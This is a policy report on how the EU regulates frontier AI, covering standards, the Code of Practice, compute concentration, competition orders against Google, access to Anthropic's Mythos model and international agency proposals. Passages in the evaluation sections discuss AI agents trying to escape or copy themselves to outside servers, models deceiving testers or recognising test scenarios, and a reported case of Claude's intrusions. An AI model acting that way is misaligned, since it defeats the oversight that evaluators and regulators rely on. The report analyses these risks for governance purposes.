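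National bodies appoint the committee's experts, who work by consensus. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain the law but can't vote and don't draft standards. As long as a standard fits the law, the Commission may not interfere with its technical content.

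The committee sends its draft out for an enquiry, in which outsiders can also comment, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the adopted standard against set criteria. For example, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of compliance for the articles the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

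The first standard written for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. If a firm that sells software for sorting job applications follows EN 18286, its quality management is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, and an authority that disagrees must show why. The presumption doesn't cover whether the software is accurate or fair, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything". The firm also doesn't need the presumption yet, because Article 17 won't apply to such software until December 2027.

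### The Code as a substitute

The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Until standards for general-purpose models exist, model providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| | Code of Practice | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | Experts whom national standards bodies appointed |
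| Time taken | Nine months from the first plenary | About three years from the Commission's first request |
| Who can change it | The AI Office can propose an update, but each company decides whether to sign it | CEN and CENELEC, though the Commission decides whether to cite the new version |
| Legal effect | A recognised way to show compliance | Presumption of compliance with Article 17 |

The Code was faster partly because fewer people had to agree. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at nearly 1,000, but a small group of chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They still finished in July 2025, two months after the target reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

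The regulator also has more influence over the Code than over a standard. The AI Office chose the drafters and chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

The Code's weakness is that companies can leave it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any new version, but they may withdraw at any time. A developer that disliked a stricter rule on testing agents could decline to sign the new version. It would still have to meet the Act's duties by other means and explain how its measures do so, and it could expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

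The European Union's Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. Under the original AI Act, that approval could have given the Code general validity across the EU. Signing the Code does not give frontier developers a presumption of compliance, so the presumption would have to come from a harmonised standard or from "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can write itself when the standards bodies don't produce the standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, even for high-risk AI, where the standards were already late.

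### Late standards and a late law

JTC 21 was set up in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts for the AI Act and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

That October the standards bodies agreed to skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well and to deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

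The shortcut hasn't made up the lost time. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May 2026. A standard on logging reached the same stage that month, 15 months behind schedule, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the standard's publication date as May 2027. The Commission would then have six months to review and cite it before the first high-risk duties begin. It took three months to do this for EN 18286, so the timetable is feasible, but another delay would use up the margin. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the committee, including competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, and 35 in development.

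The standards were late, which helped to delay the high-risk duties, by 16 months for software that sorts job applications. A private committee therefore influenced when these duties would apply, even though it can't amend the law. The timetable for frontier models didn't change, probably in part because the Code was ready.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already get a certificate for the way they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, keep records and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why. The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers. An outside auditor checks the procedures, usually returns every year, and repeats the full audit after three years.

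Suppose a developer's procedure requires a safety test before each release and a manager's signature on the result. The auditor can confirm that the test took place and the manager signed. The audit doesn't establish whether the test was hard enough, because the standard sets no limit on how often an agent may try to escape and doesn't require the auditor to run the model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, 18 months before it disclosed Claude's intrusions. An auditor could have done the job well and still not have prevented them.

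The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because the two texts define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include losing money or customers, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. EN 18286 is meant to fit the Act, but it is also a management standard, so a company could follow it carefully and still build a dangerous agent.

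These certificates are useful to regulators because a company that keeps proper records can answer requests for information more fully, and its managers will find it harder to claim that nobody was responsible for a decision. If the company ignores its own procedures, the certifier can withdraw the certificate, which can harm its business when large customers require one, but only a public authority can fine the company or take its model off the market.

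### The international measurement network

People need to find out which tests for frontier models work before they can standardise them. Ten governments and public bodies do some of this work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

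The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It is separate from the US-led standards body proposed at the 2026 G7 summit.

One joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and when one model graded another's answers, people still had to check the grades. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names every member except the United States among the participants. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations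 across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise that tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. That exercise was mainly meant to improve the testing methods, so it offers little evidence about which models are safest. Neither exercise tested for loss of control directly, though an agent that can break into computers has one of the abilities it would need to escape.

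In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published non-binding advice for third-party evaluators. The AI Office could still adopt the same methods for its own evaluations, and a company would find it harder to dismiss a test that ten governments had worked on than one the AI Office had developed alone.

National interests limit this cooperation. After the December 2025 meeting, NIST (2026), the American agency that houses the federal testing centre CAISI, wrote that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. American testers are experienced, and their methods may well be the best available. But most of the leading developers are also American, so if those methods were lenient on American companies, most of the frontier would be tested leniently.

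### Expertise, and whose it is

The best argument for standards bodies is that they bring in people a regulator could not hire. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 staff, while a standards committee can use engineers whose employers pay them to attend.

Those employers have interests of their own. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that companies' central role is reasonable because they have to use the standards and know the technology. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the committee doesn't publish its experts' employers and even the Commission has no record of them. "Independents" could also include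 consultants with industry clients.

A seat on a standards committee gives a group only some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, and an association for small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management. Yet in slides that CEN-CENELEC (2026) published, the confederation described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The national bodies hold the votes, and the confederation doesn't have the 34 experts it would need to try to persuade each of them. The EU gives it about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI.

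The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Industry influence would be a bigger problem in a standard for frontier models than in one for high-risk AI. Thousands of firms with differing interests make high-risk AI, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they hold much of the knowledge of how these models fail. A committee writing a standard on loss of control would need staff from those companies, who would then help write the test for their own products.

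### Reach and speed

Standards cross borders more easily than laws. American and Chinese standards bodies both take part in ISO's work on AI, and companies anywhere can use the resulting standards without their governments signing anything. At a hearing of the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, an adviser from the employers' group BusinessEurope called the link between European and ISO standards essential to keep the world market from splitting. But a global standard may not fit local law, as the EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 shows.

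The claim that standards are quick to revise has less support. Changing a standard doesn't require a parliamentary vote, but a new version still has to go through drafting, an enquiry and a Commission review before it has legal effect. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a detailed standard for testing agents could be out of date before the Commission cites it.

### One duty in three texts

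The duty to evaluate a model for loss of control comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't mention loss of control, and no harmonised standard supplies the protocols.

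The Code makes the duty more specific by naming loss of control as a risk that signatories must always assess. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires them to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. They must also try to stop the model from deceiving its testers and, with some exceptions, must bring in outside evaluators. Under the Code, the company still decides how many times to run the test and what to count.

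Those choices can decide the result. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server in 2 runs out of 1,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Company A runs the test 500 times and counts only successful copies. Its chance of finding nothing is:

(1 − 0.0002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Company B runs the same agent 3,000 times and counts every attempt. Its chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

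Company A will probably report a clean result and Company B almost certainly won't, even though their agents are identical. A standard could fix the number of runs, the tools the agent gets, the time limit and what counts as an attempt. The AI Office could then compare companies' reports, which it can't do reliably now.

Such a standard would be difficult to write because the Commission wants tests that others can reproduce, but if the exact scenarios are public, developers can train on them and models may learn to recognise them. A workable compromise might be to publish the method and let government testers, such as the members of the measurement network, keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

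The standard could also include a pass mark, as China's document on chatbot answers does. Engineers can measure how often an agent tries to escape and how uncertain that measurement is, but setting a pass mark also requires deciding how much of that risk the public should accept. That is a political decision, and a private committee whose members are mostly unknown to the public is poorly suited to make it.

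## Can the regulator limit the concentration of AI capability in a few companies and countries?

The Commission can help smaller AI companies reach European customers, but it has little power over who owns the chips or trains the best models. Lawmakers didn't write the AI Act to limit concentration. The tools that affect it are competition law, public investment and export controls, and the American and Dutch governments set the most important export controls.

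### Who owns the computing power

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest owners of AI computing power, all American companies, held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent at that point, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta alone. Epoch AI converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, that could do as much work. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total.

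Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage market share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
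| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| All others | 5.75 million | 28.75% | At most 139 |

The last figure is based on the assumption that none of the other owners is larger than Oracle. The index is then between about 1,240 and 1,380. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated.

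Concentration is much higher when measured by country instead of by company. The five companies alone give the United States a 71 per cent share, and 71² is already about 5,000. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of AI computing infrastructure.

Capability at the frontier is more concentrated still. In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind, and the models of France's Mistral, the EU's leading developer, also trailed the American ones. Nobody has an agreed way to measure a company's share of capability, but if the three leaders had a third each, the index would be:

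3 × 33.3² ≈ 3,300 by company, and 100² = 10,000 by country

If three more American companies caught up, the company figure would fall to about 1,700 and the country figure wouldn't move.

### What the index leaves out

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although it owned very little. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs advertising systems or serves other businesses. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, and an index based on chip ownership might not show the change.

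The index also treats companies as independent when they aren't. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Anthropic's main suppliers are Google and Amazon, and Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude. A supplier that competes with its customer could raise prices or give its own laboratory the newest chips first.

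The location of chips matters too, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't break down its ownership figures by country. A chip that Microsoft owns in Ireland is within reach of the Irish police, but American export law can still affect what Microsoft does with it. The index would be close to its maximum further up the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the machines TSMC needs to print their finest patterns.

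### Why safety powers don't reach it

Neither the AI Act nor the Code's list of compulsory risks names concentration of power, but the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to models that significantly affect the EU market through their reach. The Commission could argue that heavy dependence on one model fits this description. It would struggle to win, because the risk must also be specific to the model's capabilities, and market share mostly depends on other things. Even if it won, it could only order the provider to reduce the risk, perhaps by giving customers notice before any shutdown. It couldn't make the provider share its weights or give up chips.

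Taking a model off the market can even increase concentration. Suppose three American providers each serve a third of European demand, and the Commission withdraws one provider's model after an agent escapes. The company keeps its weights, its staff and its customers elsewhere, and can use the freed chips to train its next model. Its European customers move to the other two providers. The index for the European market then rises from about 3,300 to:

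2 × 50² = 5,000

Stopping a dangerous agent may justify that, but the Commission would have made Europe more dependent on the two remaining companies.

### Google's phones and its search data

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was written to address market power. It imposes duties on gatekeepers, companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. The Commission doesn't first have to prove that a gatekeeper has abused its position. The services covered include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. General-purpose AI models are not on the list, so the Commission has to regulate the products around them.

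On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two binding orders to Google. The first gives rival AI assistants access to Android features that Google had kept largely for its own assistant, Gemini (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). About 60 per cent of EU phone users have an Android device. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Scott Morton (2026) uses the April draft order to describe four things an assistant needs from the phone.

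| What the assistant needs | What Google reserved | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to call it | A long press on the home button; the "Hey Google" listening chip | The same button, and wake words for rivals |
| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone, open to one assistant at a time | Equal access, at the same time as Gemini |
| The ability to act | Channels for operating other apps | The same channels, under the user's supervision |
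| Computing resources | Google's small on-device model; running in the background | Equal access to both |

Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, argues that the order could stop the market for assistants from tipping, which is when one company pulls so far ahead that rivals can't recover. Most people carry one phone, so if a rival's assistant can't see the screen or book a taxi, they will use Gemini even if the rival's model is better. The rival then loses the user interactions it needs to improve, and falls further behind. In her account, Google secured its position in search this way, by paying phone makers, browsers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year for default placement. American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo the result, largely without success.

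The final order was softer than the draft she analysed. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds that twelve of the draft's thirteen features survived, but five of them now require certification, which Google administers. Google can therefore decide which of its competitors qualify.

There is reason to check AI assistants that read the screen and operate other apps, because they could do serious damage if an attacker took them over or the underlying model strayed from its instructions. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that the Commission's demands on Google will make AI less secure. An independent certifier could check the assistants' security without putting a competitor in charge.

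The second order concerns search. Google has more than 90 per cent of the European market, and its record of what people type and click helps it improve its results. The DMA has required it to share this data since March 2024. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that Google's first offer removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, excluded AI chatbots and had no meaningful uptake.

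Under the order, chatbots with a search function qualify if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service or, for newer companies, more than €50 million of investment. Google must remove names, account details and unusual queries, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people who share a location, device type and language. Recipients get the data at least seven days late, for up to five years, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it.

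Companies that receive Google's data under the order may not use it to train general-purpose AI models. A small European company could therefore use the data to teach its chatbot to find better web pages, but not to build a more capable model. The order reduces Google's advantage in search but not in building models.

The Commission issued both orders quickly by the standards of competition law, opening the proceedings in January 2026 and finishing them in under six months. But Google doesn't have to start sharing the search data until January 2027, almost three years after the duty began, and Android users will see the changes only from July 2027. The procedure carries no fines, so the Commission would have to open a separate case if Google ignored the orders.

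The Commission has moved about as fast under ordinary competition law. It began investigating Meta in December 2025 for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In June 2026 it announced an order requiring Meta to readmit them while the case continued, to prevent "serious and irreparable harm" to competition (European Commission, 2026).

Opening Android may benefit OpenAI and Anthropic most, since they already have leading models and mainly lack a phone of their own. That would still be useful, because three strong assistants would constrain one another, but it would not reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. Scott Morton also points to Apple's partnership with Google over Gemini, announced in January 2026. If Gemini powered the built-in assistants on both iPhones and Android phones, opening Android would solve only half the problem. She wants the Commission to investigate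 the partnership separately.

### Clouds and mergers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud services regulated under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) on 8 December 2026. They have six months to comply, after which they must make it easier for customers to move their data and switch between software services (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). A gatekeeper that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits cloud computing.

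Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services do not meet the DMA's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's preliminary position is that they should still be designated because they are important gateways between businesses and their customers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, objects in *Clouded Judgment* that the Commission confuses being large with being a gatekeeper. The law requires an "entrenched and durable position", and the companies could ask a court to decide whether the Commission has shown one.

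AI developers find it harder to move their software than their data. A start-up that has tuned its training programs to Amazon's Trainium chips can't run them unchanged on Google's chips. The decision also leaves out Google's cloud, although Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else. Easier switching between clouds doesn't create more chips, so a start-up that is free to leave one supplier may still find no spare capacity at another.

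EU merger control can stop a leading AI company from buying its rivals, but the main thresholds for review are based on turnover. The companies must generally have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two must each have more than €250 million in the EU. A young AI company can be worth billions and still have too little turnover to meet the EU threshold.

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, an American start-up, exposed a gap in the European Commission's power to review mergers. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. The Commission considered this a merger in substance, and seven member states asked it to investigate. The Court of Justice then ruled, in a case about a cancer-testing company, that a state can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. The states withdrew their requests,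 and the Commission dropped the matter. It had also examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and concluded that Microsoft hadn't gained lasting control.

Some EU member states can now call in smaller deals for review. In 2024, Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software firm Run:ai to the Commission, which approved it. Better thresholds would help with future deals, but they wouldn't affect a company that gets ahead by training better models, which is mostly how the current leaders got ahead.

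### Building capability in Europe

A regulator can also try to create a new leader instead of restraining the existing ones. The EU and its member states jointly own a network of supercomputers, and by late 2025 they had chosen 19 sites, called AI factories, where start-ups and researchers can get computing time. The Commission also proposed up to five much larger gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

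If each of those chips did the work of two H100s, the five sites would have the equivalent of one million H100s, or about 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. That total is growing quickly, and if it doubled every year, the sites' share would fall to little more than 1 per cent after two years.

A small share could still be enough to train a frontier model. At 40 per cent efficiency, a single site running for 90 days could perform:

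100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 60 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Europe would therefore not need to match American computing power to train one very large model, but it would need far more computing power than the training itself requires to run the experiments beforehand and serve hundreds of millions of users afterwards. It would also have to keep researchers whom American companies can pay much more.

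In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that the Act belongs to a package that also covers chips and software, with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade, but that the Commission hadn't settled how to pay for it. The proposal would require strong European sovereignty for only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads an initiative for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

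The Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission announced in October 2025, is meant to bring European companies and researchers together and support them with public computing power. By December 2026 no European model had matched the American leaders, though one year is a short time to judge the initiative.

A joint public laboratory would go further. The Centre for Future Generations proposed one in 2025, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and estimated that it would cost around €30–35 billion over its first three years. Member states would pool their money, own the model and decide together who could use it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has suggested a wider consortium in which the EU would share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Either arrangement would give its members a model that no foreign government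 could switch off, although they would still need foreign chips to build the next one.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the largest American systems. She would rather it built smaller, more efficient models, and asks whether a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of closing it. The gap probably doesn't justify that cost for summarising documents or answering customers. Defending a hospital's network is different, because the attacker may be using the best model available.

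### Who controls the chips

The United States can restrict sales of advanced AI chips because Nvidia, their main designer, is American and US export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. The Netherlands decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines, and has long kept the most advanced ones out of China. In the EU, national authorities issue export licences for goods with both civil and military uses. The Commission coordinates the common list of these goods but can't grant or refuse a licence.

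American controls have coincided with a fall in China's share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that smugglers brought more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies had the equivalent of about one million H100s, so another 100,000 would raise their share of the world total only from about 5 per cent to 5.5. These figures leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China has responded to the controls by making more of its own chips, and in the past year Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new computing power, at least on paper.

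These controls concentrate capability in one country by design. Their defenders argue that this capability is safer with democracies than with an authoritarian rival. European governments largely agree about China, but the United States can use the same power against them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given ten EU states nearly free access to American AI chips and limited how many the other 17 could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May before companies had to comply. If the rule had stayed in force, Washington would have decided where in the EU's single market companies could build large data centres, and the Commission could only have protested.

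ASML gives Europe bargaining power because nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines. But the threat of withholding those machines is hard to use. The decision belongs to the Dutch government, ASML depends on American parts, and a halt in deliveries would soon reduce Europe's own chip supply.

### The wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Mythos to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The EU wanted access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, but had to wait several months.

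| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic begins sharing Mythos with selected organisations |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic tells the Commission that ENISA may join them |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from using Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| Late June | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies get it back |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that Washington has relaxed the controls |
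| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to demand access to models |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

At first Anthropic showed little urgency. According to IAPP, it declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA officials, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the EU access to its new model. A Commission spokesman said that once its powers began in August, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if needed.

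Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported Anthropic's offer to give ENISA access to Mythos on 1 June. Pisonero Hernández explained in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on secure access. They were still working on this when the US order arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not include details of the security concern.

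American users got access first when Anthropic's models came back online. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also promised to let US federal authorities test future frontier models before release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait until September for access to Mythos 5. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) notes that the agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1 at that point.

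ENISA waited about 100 days after the offer. American controls accounted for only 18 of those days, and the rest were spent negotiating and setting up secure access, so the EU depended on cooperation from both Anthropic and the US government. The delay caused by the American controls is more worrying, because a government with a security concern may never have a reason to cooperate, as a company that wants European customers eventually does, and its order overrides whatever the company has promised.

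The Commission's new powers may have helped, since Anthropic agreed to share the model two months before the Commission could have demanded it. But an evaluation under the AI Act doesn't entitle ENISA to use the model to search for weaknesses in European power grids. Anthropic could also have withheld Mythos from all European customers, then argued that the model wasn't on the EU market and that the Act didn't apply.

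Having a second supplier also helped. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it received Mythos, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A second supplier protects the EU when one company is slow, but not against an American order that covers both.

Politicians across Europe concluded in June that the continent needed its own models. In November, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers made a narrower recommendation in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it, and to reduce its strategic dependencies. The capacity to evaluate AI is cheaper and could be ready sooner, but testers would still depend on others for access to the models.

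### Safety against wider distribution

Anthropic had a good reason to restrict Mythos, because a model that finds weaknesses for defenders also finds them for attackers. But the restriction also determined whose networks were protected first. Any attempt to spread capability more widely faces the same conflict between preventing misuse and widening access, as do safety rules that make frontier models more expensive to build or harder to get.

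More frontier developers would mean more places where a model could escape. If each developer had a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% with three developers, and 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% with six

Competition might also lead each developer to test less. If that raised each developer's chance to 8 per cent, the combined chance for six developers would be about 39 per cent. A European laboratory that competed on the same terms as the others could therefore make Europeans less dependent but also less safe.

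A public laboratory wouldn't have to compete on those terms. It would have no investors waiting for a launch, and its members could require outside tests before each release and accept being some months behind. Wachter adds that the fear of being left behind benefits the companies already developing the technology. But governments would feel that fear too, and a laboratory that had cost €30 billion would face pressure to show results. Spreading access is less risky than multiplying developers. The Android order, for instance, gives users a choice of assistants without requiring anyone to train another frontier model. Guaranteed supply contracts for hospitals and public authorities could also help spread access, though a contract wouldn't have stopped the American order in June.

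Open-weight models spread capability furthest. A foreign government can't cut off a European bank's access to a model the bank has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Because nobody can recall published weights, open release is the best way to reduce dependence but also the worst option for preventing loss of control. The benefit often outweighs the risk for models some months behind the frontier, whose abilities testers already know fairly well.

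Strict rules may strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain, because large developers can more easily afford to comply, just as they could more easily afford a licence. The AI Act limits this effect by reserving its most demanding duties for models above the compute threshold, and the DMA has the opposite effect because it imposes costs only on gatekeepers. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter that full enforcement would benefit European companies. That is plausible where a European developer already follows the rules and an American rival doesn't. It is less plausible for a company like Mistral if it wants to build much larger models, because its safety team would have to meet the same duties as Google's with far less money.

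Withdrawing a model would also harm Europe's own industry. When Fable 5 went offline in June, British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access, according to a member of parliament whom Nolan cites. An order from Brussels would have the same effect on European users, while their American competitors could keep using the model. With two comparable models still on sale, the lasting damage would probably be modest, but it would be much greater if the Commission withdrew the only model of its kind. The Commission should therefore make sure that hospitals and other essential users have a second supplier before it needs to act.

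A regulator strong enough to do all this would itself be powerful. The Commission can read companies' confidential safety reports, take a product off the market and tell Google how to design its phones. It also promotes European AI, so it could be tempted to treat Mistral more leniently than its rivals. Companies can challenge its decisions in court, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, though only by a two-thirds majority. More importantly, the Commission can block a frontier model but doesn't own one that it could use for its own ends.

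A public laboratory under the Commission's control would end that separation. The Commission would then compete with the developers whose secrets it reads and judge the safety of its own model. If the EU builds such a laboratory, it should answer to a body other than the Commission, and the AI Office should be able to inspect it on the same terms that apply to OpenAI.

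## Could a regulator with wider reach than the EU do more?

A world regulator could cover what the European Commission can't, including models that never leave California, training runs in China and the chips that both need. No such body exists. The strongest proposals would need the consent of the United States and China, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations.

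Most of the proposed bodies would be intergovernmental, though some would have inspectors who don't need a government's permission for each visit.

### An inspectorate

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A state declares to the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the state's accounts. If the state can't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

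In the AI version, each government would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that it did. Governments would declare their large data centres and frontier training runs. Belfield proposes that the agency start with joint model tests, building on the existing network of government testing institutes, and try out data centre inspections later. Like the IAEA, the agency would promote research and share the benefits of the technology.

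The IAEA has little power over a state that is determined to refuse inspections. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006, despite the threat of sanctions. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would be weaker still, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, which can each veto sanctions.

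An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also have too narrow a mandate to deal with loss of control. The IAEA's compulsory inspections check whether states have diverted nuclear material to weapons. Reactor safety remains a national responsibility, and the IAEA's safety standards are generally only advisory. An AI agent that escapes from a test is more like a reactor accident than a secret bomb programme. The AI agency's inspectors would therefore also need the authority to check how companies contain their models during tests.

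### Certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Aviation works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States bars airlines from opening new American routes if their home country falls short of the agency's standards.

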